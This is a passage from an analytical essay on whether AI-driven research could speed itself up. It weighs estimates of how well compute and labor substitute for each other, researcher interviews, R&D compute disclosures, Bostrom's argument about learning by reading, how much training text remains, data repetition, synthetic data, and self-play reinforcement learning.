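The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means compute and labor are strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies responded by raising compute per employee by an even larger proportion.

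This calculation treats a given amount of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But a company training much larger models may also need much larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest models:

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

*T* is the compute the company uses to train its models, and *x* is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, *x* is 1,000.

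Measured this way, the price trend reverses. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to researchers because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is within the margin of error. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

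Neither estimate is solid. Nobody had data on research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps *K*/*T* constant, so the data could not have shown whether companies cut back on large experiments as these became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

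They also point out that adding *T* to the equation should not have changed the result if raw compute were the right input. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because *K* is a fixed share of *T* in their data, so *T* alone accounts for most of what the equation is supposed to explain.

The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. With only data from 2020 onward, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The near-frontier estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks, but every check relied on the same assumption about research compute.

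### Whether experiments have to be large

The two versions differ on how better software changes the amount of compute an experiment needs. Suppose a company has ten times as much research compute as it uses for its largest training run, and each experiment is 1 percent of the size of that run. It can run 1,000 experiments. Then its software becomes twice as efficient.

If researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability as before, each experiment now needs half as much computing power and the company can run 2,000. Davidson thinks this undermines the objection, because the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers.

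If each experiment has to be 1 percent the size of the largest run, the company can still do only 1,000 experiments. It uses the better software to train a stronger model on all its chips, so 1 percent of that run takes as many chips as before.

Some methods that work on large models fail in small tests. One researcher interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) thought that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues measured a milder case, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Small tests would have understated that advantage but still shown it.

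Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it didn't. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago.

This is a good point about the field as a whole, but a weaker one about a single company. A leading company that raises its research budget as fast as its training budget can keep running the same number of large experiments. Nobody has published a count of these experiments over time, so we can't tell whether the leading companies made do with fewer.

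The most promising way around the problem is to get better at predicting large results from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the size of *x* doesn't affect *σ* as long as *x* stays fixed. But if researchers could raise *x* from 1,000 to 10,000, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. The Chinchilla study used small models to plan a much larger one, which worked because loss falls along a smooth curve. Small experiments are less informative when a method has no effect below a certain size.

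### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson also argues that AI researchers could get much more out of each chip by choosing experiments better, stopping bad ones early, making fewer mistakes and writing more efficient code. The evidence for how much this would help comes mainly from the Forethought interviews. In those interviews, held in March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered nearly the same scenario that Davidson and Houlden later simulated, in which a company has 900 times as much research labor.

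Most of them named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Their estimates of the gains varied enormously:

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of chips and staff | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× | 1.5–3× |
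| 2 | 1.5–2× | less than from no bugs | more than from no bugs | about the same as from no bugs | 3.3× |
| 3 | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× | 20× |
| 4 | 2–5× | 2–5× | very large | little | 2.5–10× |
| 5 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× | 3–10× |

Some of the disagreement is about how well people already choose experiments. One researcher thought competent colleagues choose nearly as well as anyone could, because results are noisy and past experiments are a limited guide. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI system that could pick those would gain a great deal.

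Bugs matter most in small experiments, where writing the code often takes more effort than running it. Staff have usually fixed the bugs in smaller runs before a company starts a large one. AI labor would therefore speed up small experiments much more than large ones, so the overall speedup again depends on how well small results hold at larger scales.

Several of these improvements are also overhangs rather than feedback loops. Removing bugs and idle time could make research several times faster, but only once. The interviews may overstate the gains for a company with fixed hardware, because the researchers were asked to assume that compute kept growing at its usual rate and that the AI copies had extra chips to run on.

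Forecasters working on *AI 2027* asked researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of their compute. According to Davidson and Houlden, the answer was about 40 percent. With *a* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −0.5, the production function predicts a slowdown of 77 percent. Matching the researchers' answer without changing *ρ* requires lowering *a* to about 0.13, which raises the ceiling from 4 to 55. The ceiling therefore depends as much on how scarce compute is today as on how well labor can replace it.

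Forty percent is probably too low for a whole company, though. A researcher who loses most of their compute can still learn from colleagues' large experiments. If everyone lost most of their compute, the company would run fewer of those experiments.

Davidson and Houlden mention another approach, a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland in which an AI company has a thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking a thirtieth as fast. If progress would be far slower, that would suggest that 900 times more labor would make it far faster, but this doesn't follow if labor and compute are complements. At *ρ* = −0.5 and *a* = 0.5, cutting labor by a factor of 900 makes research 240 times slower, while raising it by the same factor makes research only 3.7 times faster.

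### How far manufacturing data apply to AI

In his other replies, Davidson questions whether estimates from the rest of the economy apply to AI research. He was told that these estimates put *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.15. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

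Long-run estimates of *ρ* tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory may take decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. They could also focus on improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. One of the interviewed researchers said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little extra training, is limited more by talent than by compute.

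These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't supply a better one. Improvements to an existing model may also run out unless someone trains a new one. Davidson ultimately bases his estimate on a judgment about how much unlimited superintelligent labor could speed up software progress. He finds a maximum speedup below a factor of 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0.

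Even within that range, multiplying labor by 100,000 multiplies research by 20 at *ρ* = −0.2 and by 316 at *ρ* = 0. Davidson concludes that limited compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion early on but could well do so later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will raise effective training compute by a factor of at least 100,000 within a year.

### Where the compute goes

Better data on research compute appeared in 2026, when two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares to the public and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the totals with the estimated cost of training the models each company released:

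| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. Research's share would be smaller if measured in operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

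At OpenAI, this other work cost about nine times as much as the final runs, far from the one-third in Whitfill and Wu's data. This ratio wouldn't bias their estimates unless it changed over time, since a constant multiple doesn't change the slope. One figure per company isn't enough to tell whether it changed. Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies find them valuable, but not whether more researchers could replace those experiments.

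Anthropic's figures are more recent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic did not disclose how much of that went to experiments. It said that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could have earned revenue from the chips it kept for research.

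Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. If the number of experiments strictly limited progress, we would expect companies with less compute to fall far behind. But they can learn from what the leaders have already tested, which AI researchers at the leading company could not do. For example, Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

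A sharper test may soon be possible, because AI researchers run on the same kind of chips as experiments. Suppose a company splits its research chips equally between the two, and a new method lets each chip run eight times as many AI researchers but doesn't reduce the number of chips each experiment needs. With *a* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −0.5, the company should raise the share for experiments to 67 percent, because it has plenty of researchers and too few experiments. With *ρ* = 0.5, it should cut that share to 11 percent and use the freed chips to run more researchers.

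Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they divide their compute, which would show how that division is changing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a more direct approach, which is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much less they achieve with the small ones. METR, which has the best-informed outside view for now, saw no sign that a lack of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR had little confidence in that assessment, and Anthropic's supply of chips is still growing.

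## Learning from what humans have written

People have already run a great many experiments and written down what they found. A system that could learn from those records would gain the knowledge without using any chips to repeat the work. Bostrom called this store of existing knowledge content, and he thought it might allow a very fast gain. His argument has four premises:

1. A system can reach human-level understanding while it still knows little.
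2. It can read far faster than a person.
3. The internet and digital libraries hold much of what civilization knows.
4. Reading gives the system the abilities that this knowledge has given people.

If all four are true, the system goes from knowing little to knowing more than any human in about the time it takes to read everything.

The second premise is clearly true. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2026 model V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. That is roughly 26 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day about 600,000 years to read. The third premise is at least partly true, so the argument depends mostly on whether understanding can come before knowledge and whether reading is enough.

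### A culture overhang

In a related argument, a system already has access to human culture but learns from it badly, so a small improvement in its ability to learn could let it gain a large amount of knowledge. This situation is called a culture overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang.

A child born 20,000 years ago but raised by a modern family would probably grow up to be a fairly ordinary adult, though in its own time it would never have learned to read or do algebra. Most of the difference between a prehistoric hunter and a modern engineer therefore comes from what each could learn from other people.

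Learners also differ in how well they use the material available to them. If many copies of a 12-year-old had a thousand years and the whole internet, they would probably absorb good and bad ideas alike. Many copies of a 19-year-old with the same resources might do no better, but they would have some chance of picking good sources, dividing up the work and noticing when a plan has failed. If there is a threshold between the two, a modest improvement in judgment could make an enormous difference.

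A simple model shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose each text that a system understands gives it the background to understand *m* more, on average. Starting from one text, the total number it comes to understand is

$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

as long as *m* is below 1. The total is 2 texts when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *m* reaches 1 the sum has no limit, and the system can keep going until it runs out of library. The gain could be sudden, but it ends with the last book.

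Nobody has measured anything like *m*, and it surely differs between subjects. If a system crosses the threshold in law one year and in chemistry the next, its overall ability rises gradually even though it improves quickly within each subject.

### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who wrote the reading group's guide *Superintelligence 6* in 2014, doubted that a system would reach human level with this store of knowledge still unused. She asked why a system that reads quickly and as well as a human would not have already read most of the internet when it was a worse reader and still learning. Reading doesn't seem to require human-level intelligence, and developers will use any source of improvement they can find before reaching that level. Bostrom's large gain would occur only if the system reached human level with all of these sources untouched, and it would occur only once.

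One reader suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so the text would stay unused until the right algorithm suddenly made it readable. But the same reader recognized that the store of text can't explain why the ability to read would appear suddenly. The culture overhang argument likewise requires a separate reason to expect a sharp threshold.

Another reply works even if the system has read everything early. If it has read far more than any person and works much faster, but still reasons worse, it will be well beyond human level overall once its reasoning catches up with ours. Its reading then causes no sudden jump, but makes an improvement in reasoning much more useful.

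### What language models showed

Language models are a test of the objection. As Grace expected, developers gave the models huge amounts of text while the models were still poor readers. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists the training data of 23 models, including the Pythia family, small research models from 2023 that each read 300 billion tokens. A person who reads for two hours a day for sixty years reads about 660 million words. Each Pythia model had read more than 350 such lifetimes' worth of text, but none came close to human understanding.

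OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how language models' understanding grew over several generations. GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning.

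The last two models had losses of about 0.99 and 0.91 on OpenAI's own code. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

These models also had more compute and better training methods than earlier models, so reading more text can't explain all of their improvement. But the order of events counts against Bostrom's first premise. Language models gain their understanding by reading, so none reached human-level understanding while knowing little and only then began to read.

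The fourth premise also looks too strong. Language models could answer questions about more subjects than any human expert long before they could do most experts' jobs.

This test covers only systems that learn by predicting text. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI that does not depend on human writing. If such a system reached human-level understanding before it was given that writing, Bostrom's original argument could apply to it, but its developers would need some reason not to have given it the text earlier.

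### Text that models have read but can't fully use

A model can process a text without being able to use what it says. Suppose one paper shows that a drug lowers the level of a protein, and another shows that patients with less of that protein recover faster. A model may recite both findings without ever suggesting the drug as a treatment. A better learner could get more from the same two papers, and Grace's objection does not refute this part of the overhang argument.

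Some evidence comes from models that predict text about equally well but differ greatly in ability. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, compared pretraining losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
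|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart although their losses are almost identical. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text than either, yet it scored 12 points below o3. The scores of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose, from 130 to 133 to 140, with hardly any change in loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concludes from OpenAI's record that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

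Part of the ability must already have been in the text and been brought out by later training, since what a model knows from reading makes possible the first successes that RL rewards. But a model also learns new things from its own attempts during RL, and o3 does more computation than GPT-4o before it answers. Kaplan's figures can't show how much each of these contributed.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the 22-point gain took eleven months. That is fast by the standards of the field, but it required a series of models and a lot of new training rather than one long session of reading.

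The mathematical results are the closest thing so far to a culture overhang. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76, that model began solving them one after another. Most of the mathematics behind those solutions had been in print for years, and earlier models had presumably been trained on much of it. But RL is unusually effective in mathematics because answers can be checked automatically, so it may explain the jump as much as learning from human writing does.

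### How much text is left

The most widely cited estimate is from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study by Epoch AI. They started with the number of web pages in Google's index and calculated

$$\text{stock} = \text{pages} \times \text{bytes per page} \times \text{tokens per byte}$$

Google's index has about 250 billion pages, though the number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues put the median at 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

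Villalobos and colleagues then made two adjustments. The first was for quality, because much of the web is advertising, duplicates and other text that teaches a model little. In one experiment they cite, researchers got the best results after throwing away about 90 percent of the raw text. They concluded that developers can train on between 10 and 40 percent of the web text left after removing duplicates without making their models much worse. The second adjustment raised the estimate, because a model can learn more by going through the same text several times. They assumed that repetition could multiply the useful amount by up to five.

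Twenty percent of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion tokens of good text, and a threefold gain from repetition raises this to about 300 trillion. This matches the headline estimate, which has a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

In 2022 the same researchers had estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and expected developers to have used all of it by 2024. They raised the estimate fivefold after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, and by another two to five times because developers can train on the same text more than once. The web had not grown much, but developers had learned to use more of it, which is a small example of how better learning methods can get more out of the same text.

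To forecast when the text would run out, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. One extends the growth of the largest training sets, which had been 2.4 times a year. Four years of that growth would turn the 10 trillion tokens typical of the largest sets in 2024 into about 330 trillion in 2028. The other projection starts from training compute *C*. With 20 tokens per parameter, the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND* becomes

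$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would then use about 400 trillion tokens. The combined forecast for when the stock of text will be used up has a median of 2028 and an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text would use it up sooner, in 2027 if they trained on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter.

The forecast is still in use. According to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*, the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, cites the same range of years. Training sets that developers have disclosed since then allow a rough check. The table adds figures from the technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) to the ones already mentioned:

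| Model | Year | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023 | 0.3 trillion | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 2 trillion | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion | 3% |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |

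Growth has been slower than the forecast assumed. At 2.4 times a year, the largest sets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but the largest set in the table only doubled between 2024 and 2026. If sets now grow 2.4 times a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion, they will reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. If they keep doubling every two years, they will reach it in about 2032.

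The totals also overstate how much human writing the models were trained on. A.X K2's data include text that other models generated. Web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter, by file size, of the data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family of models. Most of the rest is worked reasoning, code and similar material, including rewritten text and artificial tasks.

The leading American companies rarely disclose their training sets, but according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ operations is enough to train on about 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used far more text for the size of its model, about 670 tokens for each parameter that is active at a time. At that ratio, 10²⁶ operations would cover about 106 trillion tokens, which is still only about a third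 of the estimated stock.

Developers probably start with most of the text they can easily get and then discard most of it. That would explain the common belief that models have read the whole internet. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual training text as essentially the whole web, or at least a massive part of it. The standard source is Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that Villalobos and colleagues estimate at 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40 percent of it is worth using, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion tokens, about the size of recent training sets. Much of the remaining text is either harder to collect or of lower quality.

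### What the rest of the text could add

The 2022 scaling law suggests that going from 33 trillion to 300 trillion tokens by using the remaining text would cut the part of a model's error that comes from limited text roughly in half. This gain would be useful but not sudden, since training a model of the same size on nine times as much text takes nine times as much compute. Learning from text takes a language model a lot of compute, whereas Bostrom imagined that reading would take a machine almost none.

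A finished model can look things up while it works, which takes less compute than training on the same text, but it can hold only a limited amount of text at once. DeepSeek says V4-Pro can hold up to one million tokens, or roughly eight books. Looking things up doesn't change the model's parameters, so it loses what it has read when the session ends unless someone saves its notes.

Running out of text wouldn't stop progress immediately either, because developers could keep making models larger while using the same text. At the best split between parameters and data, the scaling law's penalties for limited model size and limited data are about equal, so even an infinitely large model could remove only about half of the reducible loss. A hundredfold increase in compute normally does the same. Epoch AI's researchers likewise found that this strategy levels off after the equivalent of about a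 hundredfold increase.

People will also keep writing, but slowly by comparison. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web grows by no more than 10 percent a year. They calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The public stock of text is therefore nearly fixed, as an overhang requires, but developers have been training models on it since before the models could understand it.

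### What people have not written down, or not published

The largest stores of unused text are private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. But adding both would delay when developers run out of text by only about a year and a half, because training sets were growing so quickly. Using private messages would also seriously violate privacy, and the text is probably low quality and split among competing companies. Developers have instead tried to buy what they need. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) describes a race between companies such as OpenAI and Google to secure more data, and DeepSeek reports that it uses both licensed and public text.

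The most valuable private records for AI research may be much smaller. An AI company's internal code, experiment logs and notes on failed ideas contain knowledge that its competitors lack. Mertens and colleagues found lasting differences between companies, which suggests that some of this knowledge is very valuable. A model used inside the company could learn from these records even if they were never published. But this would be another one-time gain, and only for the company that owns the records.

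Other knowledge isn't written down. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader objected that a system can learn theory by reading quickly, but real skill comes from practice, setbacks and reflection. A published paper usually presents the experiment that worked and leaves out the months spent deciding which ones to try. This might be one reason the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on good hypotheses too early, even though they could run hundreds of experiments. The agents had access to plenty of finished papers, but few records of how researchers decide when to persist.

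A model can learn a practical skill that no author explained if enough of the skill's results appear in writing. Few people can state the rules of their own grammar, yet language models learned to write grammatically from examples. Skills that leave little trace in text, such as handling delicate laboratory equipment, are much harder to learn this way.

Finally, the internet doesn't contain facts that nobody has found. Some of these follow from what people have already written, like the link between the two papers on the drug, or an unproved theorem. A model that reasons well enough can find them without new data, as OpenAI's results in mathematics show. But a model can't learn from reading alone whether an untested drug is safe or whether a new training method works at large scale, unless the answer follows from existing results. Villalobos and colleagues think AI systems will probably have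 to learn from interacting with the real world to know more about it than humans do.

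## Learning beyond what humans have written

Training on human writing can give a large gain only once, because the stock of writing hardly grows. Knowledge could create a feedback loop only if each model produced something that made the next one better. Once developers run out of fresh text, they can train on the old text again, have models write new text, let models practice on tasks, or have models learn from one another.

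### Reading the same text again

Researchers call one full pass through the training text an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, to measure what the later passes are worth. They assumed that text loses a fixed fraction of its value with each repetition. If there are *U* tokens of text and the model rereads them *k* times after the first pass, the total is worth as much as *D*′ fresh tokens:

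$$D' = U\left[1 + k^{*}\left(1 - e^{-k/k^{*}}\right)\right]$$

They estimated the constant *k*\* at about 15. At that value, four epochs are worth 3.7 times as much as one, 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times as much. In one comparison, a model that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a same-sized model that read 178 billion different tokens once.

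The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it allows the benefit to level off but never to reverse. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting anything else. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated training directly with training on fresh text. A second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

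These limits depend on the training method. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens. Adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20, and further changes, such as cutting the documents into new sequences for each epoch, raised it to 32. But smaller batches require more adjustments, which must happen one after another. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years of training to get near its best result.

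*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. The best method was to train many models separately on the same text and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result this method could reach. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) combined up to 128 models saved at different points in training, most of which had learned partly from the model saved before them. With 256 epochs in total, this was about 12 times as data-efficient as a standard small model. Increasing the total to 960 epochs, nearly four times as much training, raised this only to 12.9 times.

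Researchers measured the gains from smaller batches and combined models on small collections of text, from 100 million to a few billion tokens, so the gains may differ for models trained on trillions. With any one method, training repeatedly on the same text soon stops helping, but researchers can keep looking for better methods, which makes data efficiency part of the software loop.

### How little text a child needs

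People learn language from far less text than any of these models. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, estimate a child's early input at 10 to 100 million words. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) estimates that a child has received 100 million words by about age 12. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on roughly 260,000 times that amount. If the 12.9-fold gain held for large models, it would close about a fifth of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

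The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, since no twelve-year-old can answer exam questions in both law and medicine. Children also learn from more than words. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists several possible reasons children learn so efficiently, including concepts they already have, what they perceive through their senses, and how other people respond to them.

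Feng and colleagues trained small models on transcripts of conversations recorded in 20 families, about 2.8 million tokens in all, to test what models could learn from children's own input. Given two sentences, the standard model chose the grammatical one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It scored 50 percent on questions about basic world knowledge, no better than guessing. The test was hard because the transcripts contain fewer words than a child hears, but the results suggest that children learn much of what they know about the world from things the transcripts leave out.

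The 260,000-fold gap is therefore probably an overestimate of how much better a system could learn from text alone, but closing even a small part of it would matter a great deal. With a method that was 100 times as data-efficient, a system could learn as much from the text developers already have as it would from 100 times that amount today. That would be a new overhang, which a developer could use as soon as it had enough compute to train with the new method.

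### Text that models write

Developers already train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. A developer might ask a model to rewrite a web page as a textbook passage or to write a worked solution to a problem. In the technical report for Kimi K2, a model trained ten times on the same text answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites answered 28.9 percent correctly.

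Rewriting makes a text easier to learn from, but it doesn't add any facts. It also carries a risk if models keep learning from each other's output. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently colored tails.

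This happens because a limited sample tends to miss rare things, and the next model can't learn what the sample leaves out. Suppose a program estimates the spread of people's heights from 100 measurements, then generates 100 new heights for the next program to use. On average, the variance shrinks by 1 percent each time. After 100 generations, only 37 percent of it is left, and the very tall and very short heights have disappeared.

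Keeping some real data largely prevents this. In Shumailov's experiment, the models deteriorated only slightly when a tenth of the original text stayed in the mix. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, if the first generation's error is *e*, then after *n* generations it is

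$$e_{\text{replace}} = n\,e \qquad e_{\text{add}} = e\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

With replacement the error grows without limit, but with accumulation it never exceeds 1.64 times the original error.

Mixing in real data prevents a decline, but lasting improvement from synthetic data requires a way to separate good output from bad. If a model solves a fifth of a set of problems and a reliable program discards the wrong answers, the next model can learn only from correct solutions. The new information comes from the checking program, and the process can repeat as long as that program stays reliable.

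It has to be very reliable, especially on hard problems. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones:

| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

A filter that works well on problems the model can already solve may therefore let through mostly errors on the problems the model most needs to learn from.

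### Learning from practice

The purest example of reinforcement learning (RL) is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without studying any human games. At its center is a neural network that takes in a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. AlphaZero improved it by repeating four steps:

1. Before each move, use the network to explore many possible continuations, and choose the move that looks best after this search.
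2. Play a whole game against itself in this way.
3. Train the network to suggest the moves that the search chose and to predict who won.
4. Use the improved network to guide the search in the next games.

The search always plays better than the network alone, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. In AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, the finished network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Improving the network also improves the search, creating a feedback loop in which the program generates its own knowledge.

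AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, using thousands of specialized chips. It overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. After that its progress slowed, so even self-play gave diminishing returns.

Games suit this method unusually well. A computer can simulate them perfectly, and the rules determine who wins. The opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the games never become too easy. Mathematics and programming have some of these advantages, because a proof checker or a set of tests can check an attempt within seconds. But it can take years to find out whether a medical treatment or a business plan was a good idea, and a bad plan may succeed through luck.

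Even in mathematics, somebody has to supply problems of the right difficulty. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem, finding out whether it succeeded gives one bit of information. If its chance is 1 percent, the result gives only 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. The same is true of a problem it solves 99 percent of the time. As a model improves, it learns less from its old problems and needs harder ones.

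Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a language model that learned to reason mainly in this way. The company first trained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, leaving out text from other models as far as possible. It then trained the model with RL, without first giving it examples of reasoning to copy, and the model kept improving over thousands of training steps. It eventually scored 97 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition.

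The improvement was log-linear, meaning that the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of steps was multiplied by the same factor. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds ten points, the next ten points take another 9,000 steps. For progress to speed up, the cost of each RL step would have to fall faster than the number of steps needed for each gain rises.

### Silver and Sutton's forecast

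David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this kind of learning will overtake learning from human data. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers have used up most of the high-quality human data, or soon will.
2. A system that imitates people can match them at many things, but is unlikely to go far beyond them.
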